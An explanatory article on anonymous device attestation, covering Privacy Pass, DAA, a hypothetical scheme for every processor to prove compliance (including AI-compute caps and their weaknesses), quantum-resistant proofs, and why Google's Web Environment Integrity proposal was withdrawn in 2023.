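| A zero-knowledge proof doesn't reveal the credential behind it | Mathematics | A faulty or sabotaged device, or a rule that itself identifies the owner |
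| Every device receives the same issuer key | Separate parties | An issuer that cooperates with the mirrors |
| No relay knows both the address and the website | Separate companies | Shared records, or an observer who sees both ends |
| The checker doesn't know which website the visitor is using | Separate companies | Comparing logs by time |
| Companies delete their logs | Law and contracts | A secret breach, or an order to keep them |
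| Nobody uses the proofs for a new purpose | Law and contracts | A change in the law or the terms |

Only the first two hold against a government that can compel every company, and they also require an honest device. Law can still protect owners well where courts are independent and officials obey them. But a system covering every processor would outlast any particular government, and a later government could change the law without changing any chips.

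### What a missing proof reveals

A website also learns something when a device fails a check or its owner refuses it. Suppose 99 per cent of devices show a valid token when asked. A valid token reveals almost nothing about the owner, because it rules out only 1 per cent of devices. Failing to show one rules out the other 99 per cent, which gives the website about 6.6 bits of identifying information. In a town with 100,000 devices, that leaves about 1,000 the visitor could be using.

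Davidson and colleagues point out that a website cannot necessarily tell whether a device failed the check or ignored the request. This hides the owner's reason for not presenting a token, but still places the owner in the smaller group of people who don't present one. That group would include people with old devices, people who chose their own operating system and people who object to being checked. Not passing reveals more about the owner as the check becomes more widespread. If only half of all devices had tokens, the absence of one would reveal a single bit of information.

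### Asking for more than the original question

A basic Privacy Pass token shows only whether the device passed the issuer's check. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols with Public Metadata* (Hendrickson and Wood, 2026) specifies tokens that carry further information, visible to the device, the checker, the issuer and the website. One example is an app's version. A service that wanted to prove the version with basic tokens would need a separate issuer for each version, whereas one issuer with one key would be enough with the new tokens.

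They argue that issuers can already attach the same information by using many keys, so the new tokens need not reduce anyone's privacy. That is correct for a given amount of information. But managing many keys is slow and costly, which discourages issuers from attaching much, and the new tokens remove that obstacle. Other researchers have designed tokens with hidden information that only the holder of a special key can read. An issuer could use this information to mark suspected fraudsters, who could not object because they would not know about the label.

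What a token proves can also change. Privacy Pass began as a way to skip CAPTCHAs, and Kutyłowski and Sobolewski now recommend considering it for age checks, because it is already standardised and could quickly replace more intrusive methods. They note that it could prove any fact with a yes-or-no answer. Their reasoning is sensible for age checks, but it would apply equally to further requirements. Once every processor can obtain a token for running approved firmware, an issuer could also require the owner to live in a certain country or hold a certain licence before signing the token. The chip and the token format would stay the same, and websites could tell only that the token was valid.

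Davidson and colleagues require anyone who extends Privacy Pass to analyse and justify the effects on privacy. The IETF can insist on this before it publishes a standard, but it can't force an issuer to do the same when the issuer keeps the standard token and changes what people must do to get one.

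## Could every processor prove that it follows the rules?

Nobody has built a system in which every processor proves that it follows rules. The closest plans concern the chips that train and run large AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. That is fewer than one chip in 400,000, so a system for every processor would have to cover at least 400,000 times as many chips.

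### What the plans for AI chips protect

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record the work, sign statements about it, and block work that breaks a rule. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its signing key.

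This design mainly protects the secrets of states and AI developers. Guarantee processors could combine their records to prove that a company trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the model's design. The company stays identifiable, because a rival government wants to know who is making the promise.

David Dalrymple, who devised the idea, originally imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves and report nothing, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent. Nobody could justifiably trust a new enclosure without occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. A later update could also make the chips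 start reporting, and it would be very hard to write permanent firmware that reliably prevented this.

O'Gara and colleagues consider individuals' privacy as well as trade secrets. They cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave US agencies a built-in way to listen to calls and was never widely used, partly because of privacy objections. They suggest exempting gaming graphics cards and all chips not designed for AI, which would leave most of the world's computing unmonitored. But they also propose a registry of chips' public keys that a regulator could compare with ownership records. Data-centre chips belong mostly to companies, but extending the registry to phones would list most of the population. O'Gara and colleagues add that the exemptions might have to shrink if cheaper hardware became able to train dangerous models.

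*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 such mechanisms are to practical use. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, and customer identity checks and chip registries are achievable soon. Guarantee processors and on-chip meters still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The methods that identify owners are therefore closer to use than those that could hide details.

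None of the three proposals would cover ordinary consumer devices. Petrie and colleagues argue that restricting small-scale computing is mostly futile, because a determined person can always find some unrestricted machines. Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to catch miniature AI systems would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

### A universal design from known parts

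The following system does not exist, but engineers have built or published a design for each of its main parts. Suppose an authority wants a monthly report from five billion processors:

1. In the factory, each chip generates a secret that never leaves it. The manufacturer confirms that the chip is genuine and signs the secret without seeing it, as in DAA. Intel's EPID is a precedent for equipping chips with anonymous keys by the billion, although Intel generated those keys itself.
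2. The authority publishes a compliance statement, such as "this chip runs firmware from list 12", in a public log. Every chip receives the same statement, list and issuer key, because a special version would mark whoever received it.
3. Once a month, the chip proves in zero knowledge that it is genuine and that its measured software satisfies the statement.
4. The chip attaches a pseudonym computed from its secret and the month. If it reports twice in one month, the authority sees the same pseudonym and counts it once. Nobody can match the pseudonym with next month's.
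5. The report travels through two relays run by separate companies, at a random time during the month, to hide the owner's network address and habits.
6. The authority rejects leaked keys and requires each chip to prove that it did not make any of the signatures on a blocklist.

Five billion reports a month, or about 1,900 a second, would be manageable. An ordinary desktop processor from 2010 took about 0.05 seconds to verify a signature made with the elliptic-curve version of DAA, so about 100 such processors could handle the reports, not counting the extra work of checking blocklists. Birkholz and colleagues are still drafting the standard that would add the DAA issuer to the internet's general attestation system.

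A chip that doesn't report is a harder problem. If 4.9 billion of 5 billion chips report, the authority knows that 100 million are missing but not which ones. Their owners may have tampered with them, thrown them away or gone on holiday, and the authority can't ask because it doesn't know who those owners are.

The report would therefore have to unlock something the owner needs. The authority could answer each valid report with a signed permit, without which the chip would slow down or stop. Petrie and colleagues describe expiring licences of this kind, and Ansari mentions a proposal under which a graphics chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence ran out. Such permits would let the authority enforce its rules without identifying owners, but owners would lose much of their control. Anyone whose report failed would have a nearly useless machine, and the authority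 could disable a whole class of devices by changing the statement.

### Testing the design against four rules

Whether the reports can stay anonymous depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the chip has to prove | Can the owner stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware | Its measured firmware is on the published list | Yes |
| A valid licence | It holds an unexpired licence tied to its secret | Yes, if many owners hold the same kind of licence |
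| A cap on one device's workload | Its internal meter rose by less than the limit | Yes, but ordinary chips lack a suitable meter |
| A cap on one owner's total computing | All the owner's devices together stayed under the limit | No |

The firmware rule suits the design best, because a device can prove that its firmware is on a list without revealing which version it runs. The authority still decides which versions go on the list.

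For the licence rule, a licensing office could examine an applicant by name and then blindly sign a licence tied to the secret in the applicant's chip. The office would know who had a licence but not when or where they used it. All licences should expire on the same few dates, since a distinctive date would identify the holder. If only 40 companies held a certain licence, each proof would reveal that the device belonged to one of those 40.

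An authority could also undermine anonymity by refusing to deal with anonymous chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their plan for location checks, in which a chip would contact a server at a known place and use the delay in the reply to show that it was within a permitted region. The chip could do this without revealing its identity, but the server's operator could answer only chips that identified themselves.

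To enforce a cap on one device, its chip needs a meter that counts operations and that the owner cannot turn back. Advanced AI chips already have counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them. The count would also have to survive power cuts. Saving every change to flash memory would be too slow and would wear the memory out, so they suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor with enough energy to save the final value when the power fails. The chip could then prove that the month's count was below the limit without revealing the count.

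### Ten thousand truthful reports

Suppose the authority limits each device to 10²⁰ operations a month and each owner to 10²². A device would reach its limit by performing about 39 trillion operations a second all month, which a powerful gaming PC can do. If one owner has 10,000 such devices and each performs 9 × 10¹⁹ operations in a month, every device correctly reports that it stayed under its limit. Together, however, they have performed 9 × 10²³ operations, 90 times the owner's limit and more than the 5.8 × 10²³ that Ansari gives for training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022.

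The authority receives 10,000 valid reports with 10,000 different pseudonyms, just as it would if 10,000 people owned one device each. Any method of telling these cases apart would have to reveal that some of the reports came from the same owner, which the anonymity is meant to prevent, so better cryptography cannot remove this conflict.

Removing the devices' anonymity would not be enough either, because a serial number identifies a chip but not its owner. The authority would also need a record of who owns every chip and would have to update it after every sale.

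Cloud computing has the same weakness. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations. If the runs were spread over several cloud companies that did not share information, each company would see only a few customers with modest workloads. This is like splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to stay below a bank's reporting threshold.

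Training one model on 10,000 scattered machines is harder than training it in a data centre, because the machines have to exchange results. But start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Ansari quotes researchers who are unsure whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models. Other work, such as guessing passwords, needs almost no communication between machines.

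Petrie and colleagues propose a partial workaround that counts the computing behind a result instead of the computing by an owner. Suppose one chip does 3 units of work on part of a model and sends it to a second chip with a signed receipt for 3. The second chip does 4 more units and issues a receipt for 7. The last chip in the chain can then prove that the finished model took fewer than 10 units, without revealing who owned any of the chips.

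This method could enforce a cap on a single model, but not on an owner who runs many unrelated jobs. Petrie and colleagues mention that a developer could evade the cap by disguising earlier work as training data, or by training several smaller models separately and combining them later. On ordinary computers, almost every file comes from another processor, so either every file would need a receipt, or anyone could bring in uncounted work as a file without one.

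### One allowance for each owner

To cap an owner's total, the authority has to ensure that each owner has only one credential. Combining an identity check with the hidden balance of Anonymous Credit Tokens would make this possible:

1. The owner shows an identity document or company registration to an issuer and receives one credential, which contains a secret that the issuer cannot see.
2. Each month, the owner presents a marker computed from that secret and the month, and receives a hidden balance of 10²² operations. A second request in the same month would produce the same marker, so the authority would refuse it.
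3. Before a device does heavy work, it withdraws part of the balance and proves that enough was left.
4. The device's meter stops the work when that part runs out.

The owner of 10,000 devices could now give each device only 10¹⁸ operations, about 1 per cent of what it did before. The authority would see the time and size of each withdrawal, but not who made it or how much remained.

The issuer would have to keep a list of everyone who had received a credential, or people could apply twice. Because the rule covers every processor, this list would include nearly everyone who owns a computer. The list would not need to record which devices they owned or how they used them.

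A simpler version would have all of an owner's devices show the same pseudonym for a month, so that the authority could add up their reports. This would reveal how many devices each unnamed owner had and, if the reports gave amounts, how heavily each device was used. A person with three devices would be hidden among millions of similar owners. But few organisations own 10,000 processors, and their suppliers probably keep records of the sales, so the authority might be able to identify them.

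Neither version would stop people from lending their allowances. The owner in the example could still do the original amount of work by paying 89 other people to use their allowances. One person could also register many companies, so the issuer would have to find out who ultimately controls each one. Ansari includes that information in the identity checks proposed for cloud customers.

Devices whose owners have no credential could not have a large allowance either. To keep the combined use of 10,000 of them within the limit for one owner, the authority could give each only 10¹⁸ operations a month, which a powerful gaming PC would use up in about seven hours. Under a cap on owners, people could therefore keep private what they do with their computers, but not that they own one.

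### Approved code and what people do with it

Even a perfect report shows only which programs the device loaded. Python, for example, is a program that runs instructions written by its user. Its hash is the same whether those instructions do a student's homework or try stolen passwords, so a rule that allows Python also allows both uses.

*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) distinguishes checks made while a device starts from checks made while it runs. Linux can keep measuring after start-up by hashing files as programs open them. That would record the student's script too, but a list of every file a person opens reveals far more than a firmware version and may well identify the person. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the list, but the authority would still need a rule that separates acceptable scripts from unacceptable ones.

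Sometimes no such rule exists. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a computer system for security holes. The search is the same whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them, and the chip cannot detect what the user does with the results.

Approved code can also have flaws. If an attacker exploits a flaw in approved firmware while the device is running, the hash taken at start-up doesn't change, so the device can still truthfully report that it loaded approved firmware. The authority could remove the faulty version from its list as soon as the flaw was found, but then every device that had not yet received a patch would fail the check. If the authority waited for the patch, attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

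### Old, second-hand and shared machines

Many processors now in use have no secure hardware and cannot produce a trustworthy report. If the authority refused them, their owners would have to replace working machines, but if it exempted them, anyone who wanted to avoid the rules could buy one. An exemption for 5 per cent of five billion devices would cover 250 million.

A plug-in security chip would help only a little. It could prove that it was genuine, but it would have to rely on the old computer to measure the software, and a tampered computer could send false measurements. O'Gara and colleagues favour upgrading existing AI chips, because the number without such mechanisms keeps growing while engineers design new chips. They assume that an AI chip lasts around three years. Cars and household appliances last much longer, so their old processors would take far longer to disappear.

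Second-hand sales cause less trouble under the basic design than with owner credentials. If somebody sells a laptop mid-month, the buyer inherits that month's pseudonym and the remaining workload allowance, and both change when the next month begins. With owner credentials, the seller has to remove theirs before the sale, or the buyer's work would count against the seller's allowance. The chip could erase the credential during a factory reset, so the authority would not need to record the sale, but someone whose laptop was stolen would need another way to cancel the link between the laptop and their credential.

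A library computer may have 50 users a day. If the library's credential covers the machine, one user's heavy work could use up the allowance for the other 49. If each user must bring a credential, people without one cannot use the computers. Cloud servers raise the same problem on a larger scale, since one server may run jobs for many customers and one customer may use thousands of servers. The cloud company would have to count each job against the customer's allowance, and it usually knows who its customers are.

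### Why old reports need protection from future computers

A processor in a car or a factory may run for decades. If a large quantum computer is built in that time, it could break the RSA and elliptic-curve mathematics behind today's anonymous proofs, which would affect new and old reports differently.

An attacker could forge reports only once such a computer existed. They could then compute an issuer's secret key from its public key and create credentials for any number of imaginary chips. The authority could respond by rejecting proofs of the old type, if genuine chips could switch to a new one. But Ansari notes that cryptography built into hardware often cannot be replaced without replacing the hardware. For example, one proposed off-switch for AI chips stores an elliptic-curve public key in permanent memory. Anyone who worked out the matching private key could issue permits for all of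 those chips.

Firmware is a particular concern because devices depend on it for years and it is hard to update. Someone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could install false firmware beneath all the other checks. D'Onghia and Lioy therefore call for an immediate move to quantum-resistant signatures.

The anonymity of old reports is a more urgent problem, because nobody can restore it later. An observer can store reports now and analyse them once a quantum computer exists. In the small-number example of DAA, a chip with the secret 7 showed a shop the pseudonyms 2 and 8 on two days, and showed a forum 4 and 3. Nobody can feasibly link such pseudonyms today if the numbers are large enough. But each pseudonym is a known number raised to the power of the chip's secret, and a quantum computer could work out that secret. It would get 7 from all four pseudonyms, which would link the four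 visits.

It could also identify the chip. Working out the secret from the pseudonym the chip gave the issuer when it joined would link the chip's identity to every report it had made. Jeudy and Sanders (2026) confirm in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* that the pseudonyms in conventional EPID systems are untraceable only while this kind of mathematical problem remains hard.

A quantum computer couldn't break the anonymity of Privacy Pass tokens made with blind RSA signatures, because that anonymity doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. But the tokens contain no pseudonym, and the universal design needs one to count each chip only once. A system that uses pseudonyms would therefore need quantum-resistant ones from its first day. If chips sold in 2030 stayed in use until 2050 and the authority kept reports for ten years, the anonymity would have to last until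 2060.

### How large quantum-resistant proofs are

Most of the replacements use lattice mathematics, in which small errors hide a secret. The chip multiplies public numbers by its secret numbers and adds a small error to each result. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations for the secret, but with errors and enough numbers, no known method is practical, even on a quantum computer. For example, working modulo 97, a chip with the secret 5 and the public number 40 multiplies them to get 200, takes the remainder, 6, and adds an error of 1 to get 7. Trying every possible secret would be easy here, but real designs use far too many numbers for that.

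Chen, Hough and El Kassem's *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation* describes a DAA scheme whose signatures take 37.7 kilobytes, including a pseudonym of about 4 kilobytes made from 1,024 numbers. The chip's key takes 0.77 kilobytes, and the proof the chip sends when joining a group takes 14.4. The host computer shares the work, as in ordinary DAA. One group could contain about a trillion chips, more than enough for five billion processors. The scheme in *A Framework for Efficient Lattice based DAA*, from 2019, needed signatures of about 2 megabytes.

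These figures come from calculations because Chen and colleagues had not yet built the scheme, and they give no speeds for it. Current TPM commands suit the older mathematics, so the chips would also need new commands. Argo, Güneysu and colleagues have fully implemented one difficult component in software, the general proof system on which the scheme relies, as part of their own anonymous credentials. *Practical Post-Quantum Signatures for Privacy* (Jeudy, 2025) lists proof sizes for several other lattice credentials, and the recent ones have proofs of 62 to 1,878 kilobytes. The credential with the smallest proof depends on newer and stronger assumptions, and the DAA scheme relies on a related assumption.

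Blocking a device by one of its signatures takes much more data. Jeudy and Sanders report that an earlier lattice version of EPID had signatures of about 850 megabytes, and signing and verifying took hundreds of seconds. A later hash-based design needed 11.8 megabytes and almost 90 seconds with 1,000 entries on the blocklist.

The paper's own lattice design produces smaller signatures than the hash-based one. Earlier lattice designs included a zero-knowledge proof about every entry on the list. In the new design, the device makes a single proof and adds a short piece of data for each entry, which the verifier uses to do the comparisons itself. The signatures still grow with the list, but much more slowly.

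For comparison, Jeudy, Roux-Langlois and Sanders (2023) put today's group signatures at 0.16 kilobytes. The table also includes ordinary quantum-resistant signatures, with sizes from D'Onghia and Lioy.

| Method | Hides the device? | Resists quantum computers? | Size | Time to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, an ordinary signature | No | No | 0.06 KB | A few milliseconds or less on a computer |
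| Elliptic-curve group signature | Yes | No | 0.16 KB | Under 20 milliseconds for Intel's EPID |
| FN-DSA, from lattices | No | Yes | 0.7–1.3 KB | Fast |
| ML-DSA, from lattices | No | Yes | 2.4–4.6 KB | Fast |
| SLH-DSA, from hashes | No | Yes | 7.9–49.9 KB | Slow |
| DAA by Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 37.7 KB | Not measured |
| Hash-based EPID with 1,000 blocked signatures | Yes | Yes | 11,800 KB | Almost 90 seconds |

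A DAA signature of 37.7 kilobytes is over 200 times the size of today's group signature, but that matters little for a report sent once a month. Five billion such reports would take up about 190 terabytes, which the authority could store on a few dozen large hard drives. The same reports with 11.8-megabyte signatures would take up 59,000 terabytes. The system would therefore need short blocklists or rapidly expiring credentials until the newer methods have been shown to work.

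Hash-based anonymous proofs are another option, because researchers have studied hash functions for longer than lattices. *Hash-based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme for groups of up to 2⁶⁰ chips, about a billion billion. The Trusted Computing Group has set minimum requirements for quantum-resistant TPMs. According to ThreatCluster's *New TCG Guidance for Quantum-Safe TPM Verification* (2026), buyers can now ask manufacturers for evidence that a chip meets them.

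Because the anonymous schemes are new, it would be risky to build one permanently into a chip that has to last decades. The chip would need a way to replace its cryptography if somebody found a weakness. But whoever controlled that update could also install a version that identifies the owner, the problem that Petrie and colleagues could not solve for AI chips. Requiring several independent organisations to approve each update would make abuse harder, unless one government could compel them all.

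## Why did Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal fail in 2023?

Nobody has tried to make every processor prove that it follows rules, so there is no direct evidence of how people would react. The closest test so far was Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which four Google engineers proposed in 2023. It would have let any website request a signed judgement on a visitor's device. Google dropped the idea about six months later, after protests from rival browser makers, digital rights groups and many programmers.

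### What a website would have received

Many websites use browser fingerprints to detect bots, fake accounts and fraudulent ad clicks. Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023), in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, hoped to replace these fingerprints with one short statement that websites could trust. Their examples included bots that view advertisements, fake popularity on social networks, cheating in browser games, and malicious apps that imitate a bank's. A check would have worked as follows:

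1. The web page asks the browser for a token and supplies a value tied to the request it is about to make, such as a session number.
2. The browser joins this value to the website's domain name, hashes the result and sends the hash to the checker. The engineers expected the checker to come from the operating system, and their example was Google Play.
3. The checker judges the device and signs a token that contains its verdict and the hash.
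4. The page passes the token to the website's server, which verifies the signature and confirms that the hash matches the request. An attacker who intercepted the token couldn't use it for a different request.
5. The website decides whether to trust the verdict. It may also ask the checker for further signals, for example whether the device is unusually active.

The token would have contained the checker's name and its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. The engineers ruled out including a unique device number. They had not decided whether to include a finer-grained verdict, a signal for limiting how much one device could do, or the browser's name.

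Including the browser's name in the token became one of the proposal's most disputed details, but the token would have been weak evidence without it. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* explains that a verdict on the device alone proves only that an attacker could afford one approved phone, which could supply tokens to any number of bots. A limit per device would force the attacker to buy more phones, but it would not stop someone from cheating at a game on one genuine device. To catch the cheat, the checker has to vouch for the browser too, including any settings and extensions that change how it behaves.

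This seems to conflict with an assurance from Wiser and colleagues that users could keep their extensions and that even a modified browser could request a token. Educated Guesswork doubted the assurance, because a website could not rely on a token from a browser with unknown modifications. The criticism is convincing for cheating in games, but it matters less for ad fraud, where a limit per device might be enough.

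### Privacy protections on paper

The checker would have received only a hash, not the name of the website. If the value in step 1 were predictable, the checker could hash it with the names of popular websites until one matched, but a long random session number would prevent that.

The browser would also have kept each website's tokens separate, so that two sites could not use them to recognise the same visitor. Private browsing windows would have had their own tokens, and users could have reset whatever produced them. The engineers wanted verdicts to be coarse, such as low, medium or high trust, because a checker could hide identifying details in a precise score.

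It was harder to stop the checker and a website from colluding to track people. Wiser and colleagues were considering having a separate company issue the tokens, as in Privacy Pass, but they rejected Privacy Pass's blind signatures because these prevent a checker from learning from websites which devices it has misjudged. They argued that the checker needs this feedback because attackers keep changing their methods. They proposed to prevent tracking "at scale" but let people inspect a limited number of attestations, subject to audits and public reports. Some tokens would therefore have been traceable, and they had not specified how many or by whom.

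### Withholding the token on purpose

Wiser and colleagues recognised that websites might use the tokens to shut out particular browsers or operating systems. Their main idea for preventing this was a "holdback". For a small percentage of device-website pairs, the device would act as if it could not supply a token. A site that turned away everyone without a token would then lose some visitors with approved phones.

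Suppose a site has a million visitors, of whom 900,000 have devices that can get tokens. If the site refuses visitors without tokens, it loses the other 100,000. With a holdback of 5 per cent, it also loses 45,000 of the 900,000. If all visitors are worth the same, refusal is worthwhile only if it makes each remaining visitor at least 17 per cent more valuable, compared with 11 per cent without the holdback. A holdback of this size would discourage some sites but not those with a lot to gain.

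According to EFF's *WEI?*, many websites would accept such a loss, or would tell the affected users to clear their browser data until they got a token. If clearing the data triggered a new draw with a 5 per cent chance of getting no token, one attempt each would leave only 2,250 of the 45,000 without one. EFF also pointed out that Google had a conflict of interest in setting the percentage, because a small holdback would let its advertising business authenticate more clicks and charge more for them, while a large one would mainly help competing browsers.

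Companies that sell fraud detection wanted no holdback. Wiser (2023), in *Intent to Prototype*, a thread on the mailing list for Chrome's browser engine, reported that these companies expected a holdback to make the tokens less useful to them. A bot could send no token, and the website would have to treat it like an honest visitor whose token the system had withheld.

Rick Byers, who helps approve new features for the engine, replied that the same was true of anyone with an old browser, a brand-new one or an objection to the system, and asked what would happen to people who wanted to build their own browser. Wiser answered that holdbacks might turn out to be the way to protect them. Wiser still hoped for a better solution, though, and the team never committed to a holdback.

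The proposal could not resolve this conflict. Fraudsters could do without tokens if websites had to serve visitors who lacked them, but letting websites refuse those visitors would deny access to people with unapproved systems. Wiser and colleagues suggested a compromise in which checkers would use published criteria to tell websites whether to trust a browser. The maker of a new browser would still need permission, but from a few checkers instead of every website.

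### From the first notice to the withdrawal

Engineers who work on Chrome's engine announce each stage of a new feature in a public post called an intent. Google's *What are Blink Intents?* describes an "Intent to Prototype" as the first checkpoint. It comes long before a feature reaches ordinary users.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April | The first version of the explainer enters the code repository |
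| 28 April | An anti-fraud group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, discusses the project |
| 8 May | Wiser posts the Intent to Prototype, with Android as the first platform |
| 12–18 May | A few people question the effect on modified phones and new browsers |
| 18 July | Objections resume on the mailing list after two months of silence, and soon spread much more widely |
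| 28 July | Byers writes that the proposal is not something he would approve in its current state |
| 21 September | A participant notes that Chrome's status page lists "no active development" |
| 2 November | Google withdraws the proposal |

Some press reports made the plan look newer than it was. gHacks' *Brave Browser won't support Google's Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), published on 31 July, dated Google's announcement to the previous week, when the explainer was already three months old. The three-month gap suggests that few people outside the field had noticed the plan earlier.

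In July, Byers reported physical threats and the publication of people's personal information, and advised the team to ignore any forum where abuse went unchecked. Another participant complained that the project's GitHub page no longer accepted comments, which left critics with few places to object. The mailing list stayed open, though moderators had to approve first-time posters.

Several of the most damaging criticisms came from people whose approval the proposal needed. Yoav Weiss, another of the engine's approvers, considered the browser's name the riskiest part of the token. Browsers built on Chrome's code often have to identify themselves as Chrome for websites to work, and a signed name would prevent this. Alex Russell of Microsoft, also an approver, wrote in August that the process did not allow approvers to accept a proposal that explained its purposes and risks so poorly. Google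 would therefore have had to change the design substantially even if nobody outside the project had complained.

On 2 November Wiser announced that the team had dropped the proposal after considering the feedback, and would archive its repository and remove its code from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The same day, Google published plans on the Android Developers Blog for a smaller replacement, the Android WebView Media Integrity API. A WebView displays web content inside an app. The app's developer can intercept or change that content, so a company whose video player appears in other people's apps may want to check that the app and phone are genuine.

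9to5Google's *Chrome not proceeding with Web Integrity API* describes the replacement. Media companies would receive a verdict on the device and the app but no user or device identifier, and apps could leave out their own names. Google had no plans to extend the replacement beyond media embedded in apps. Android apps could already request device checks through Play Integrity, so Google was keeping such checks in apps, where they were established, and out of web browsers.

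### The objections and Google's replies

The most common objection was that someone other than the device's owner would decide which software could use the web. According to *NEW*, an article by the smaller browser company Vivaldi, Google would judge browsers on Android, and Microsoft and Apple would probably do so on their own systems. It was unclear who, if anyone, would vouch for Linux, and every new browser would start out untrusted.

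Mozilla opposed the proposal as contrary to its principles for the web. According to It's FOSS, Brian Grinstead responded on Mozilla's behalf. In 2026, Mozilla wrote that users would have lost control because the checker would have decided which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and the website would have decided which browsers were.

This was already happening in apps. Lauren Liberda, a participant in the mailing-list thread who had full administrator access to an Android phone, reported that banking apps disabled some features, Snapchat did not allow logins and the McDonald's app would not start. Liberda used that access to block certain internet domains and back up apps. In reply to an earlier complaint of this kind, Wiser agreed with the concern and noted that browsing without attestation was an explicit goal of the project, but that goal depended on the holdback or something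 like it.

Critics also feared that websites would use attestation to block ad blockers. Wiser and colleagues did not list this among the proposal's uses, and said they did not intend to interfere with extensions. Educated Guesswork replied that once attestation existed, websites would have a huge financial incentive to use it against ad blockers. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, predicted that publishers would reject browsers that support extensions. Chrome on phones doesn't support them, so publishers might get away with it. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted the security writer Catalin Cimpanu, who thought the system might block phishing sites and banking malware but could also kill ad blockers.

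Google's size made these fears more plausible. Vivaldi argued that Google could require tokens on its own websites and on every site that carries its advertisements, so a browser maker that refused to supply them would lose its users. Peter Snyder of Brave nonetheless promised to leave the feature out of Brave's browser, which uses Chromium. In *Web Environment Integrity*, he described the proposal as the latest of several that moved power from users to large websites, including Google's own.

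The most extreme criticism came from the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users can study and change. Its *Web Environment Integrity is an All-out Attack on the Free Internet* (2023) predicted that governments would use the system to allow only browsers with secret access built in. The foundation presented this as a certainty, though there was no evidence that any government planned it. However, nothing in the design would have stopped a government from dictating the list of approved software.

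| Objection | Raised by | Google's reply | Would stronger anonymity have answered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens could help to track people | Participants on the mailing list | No device number, separate tokens for each site, and research into splitting the checker from the issuer | Yes |
| Checkers and websites could shut out browsers and operating systems | Mozilla, Vivaldi, EFF | Equal terms for all browsers that meet basic requirements, and possibly a holdback | In small part |
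| Websites could stop people from blocking ads or changing their software | Educated Guesswork, Snyder, Palmer | Extensions and modified browsers could still be used | No |
| Google would gain power over competitors | Vivaldi, EFF | Checkers need not belong to Google, and the proposal was open to change | No |
| Google had begun to build the feature while calling it a proposal | gHacks, FSF | Engineers always prototype in public, with the feature switched off | No |

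Mike Taylor answered the last objection by explaining that prototypes stay disabled until the approvers agree to a trial or release. His description of the process is fair, but critics who did not trust Google could reasonably see finished code as a sign that the decision had already been made.

### What better anonymity would have changed

Cryptography could have answered the objection about tracking more fully than the other objections, for example with the blind signatures of Privacy Pass. Justin Schuh, an observer with a background in the field, asked why the team had not extended Privacy Pass, which separates whether a user is genuine from the state of the device. He suspected that most of the concerns arose because WEI combined the two.

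Stronger anonymity would also have made it a little harder for websites to exclude people. If the token had hidden the browser's name, a website could not have accepted Chrome's tokens and rejected Firefox's. If it had also hidden which company checked the device, the site could not have singled out one operating system. But the site could still have refused everyone without a token, including Linux users whose systems no checker approved.

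Privacy and control overlap in a browser's ability to give websites false information about itself, which some privacy tools currently use to defeat fingerprinting. EFF objected that WEI would let a user refuse to send a description of the device but not send a false one. An anonymous yes-or-no token would reveal so little that most people would have no reason to falsify it, but somebody with an unapproved system still would, because an honest answer would mean being turned away. EFF, which summed up its position as "You are the boss of your computer," defended that person's right to give the false answer.

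### Was the dispute mainly about control?

The objectors' arguments support that reading. Snyder concentrates on whether people can inspect and modify what they receive from the web, and EFF put people's right to configure their own devices ahead of companies' problems with fraud. EFF did not want to ban attestation altogether, and could accept a manufacturer checking its voting machines, or human rights workers sending attestations to technicians they trust to find out whether their devices contain spyware. In the second example, the device's owner benefits from the check and chooses who receives the result.

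Critics also objected to Apple's tokens, even though these hide the user much better than WEI. Educated Guesswork called them bad, but less bad than WEI because they attest only to the device. Mozilla also objected in 2026 that Apple keeps control of the device.

Yet Apple had released its tokens in 2022 without a comparable outcry, which suggests that loss of control alone doesn't explain the anger at WEI. Daniel Shumway argued in the mailing-list thread that Apple's tokens had similar drawbacks and should have met similar resistance. Liberda's explanation for the difference was that no website would turn away the 80 per cent of users without Apple's system, whereas a feature in Chrome could become a condition of using the web. Russell countered that Apple's customers spend so much that its tokens already mattered to many businesses.

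Apple's tokens also don't name the browser, and they give better protection against tracking. Either difference might have helped to limit public opposition. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much anonymity contributed.

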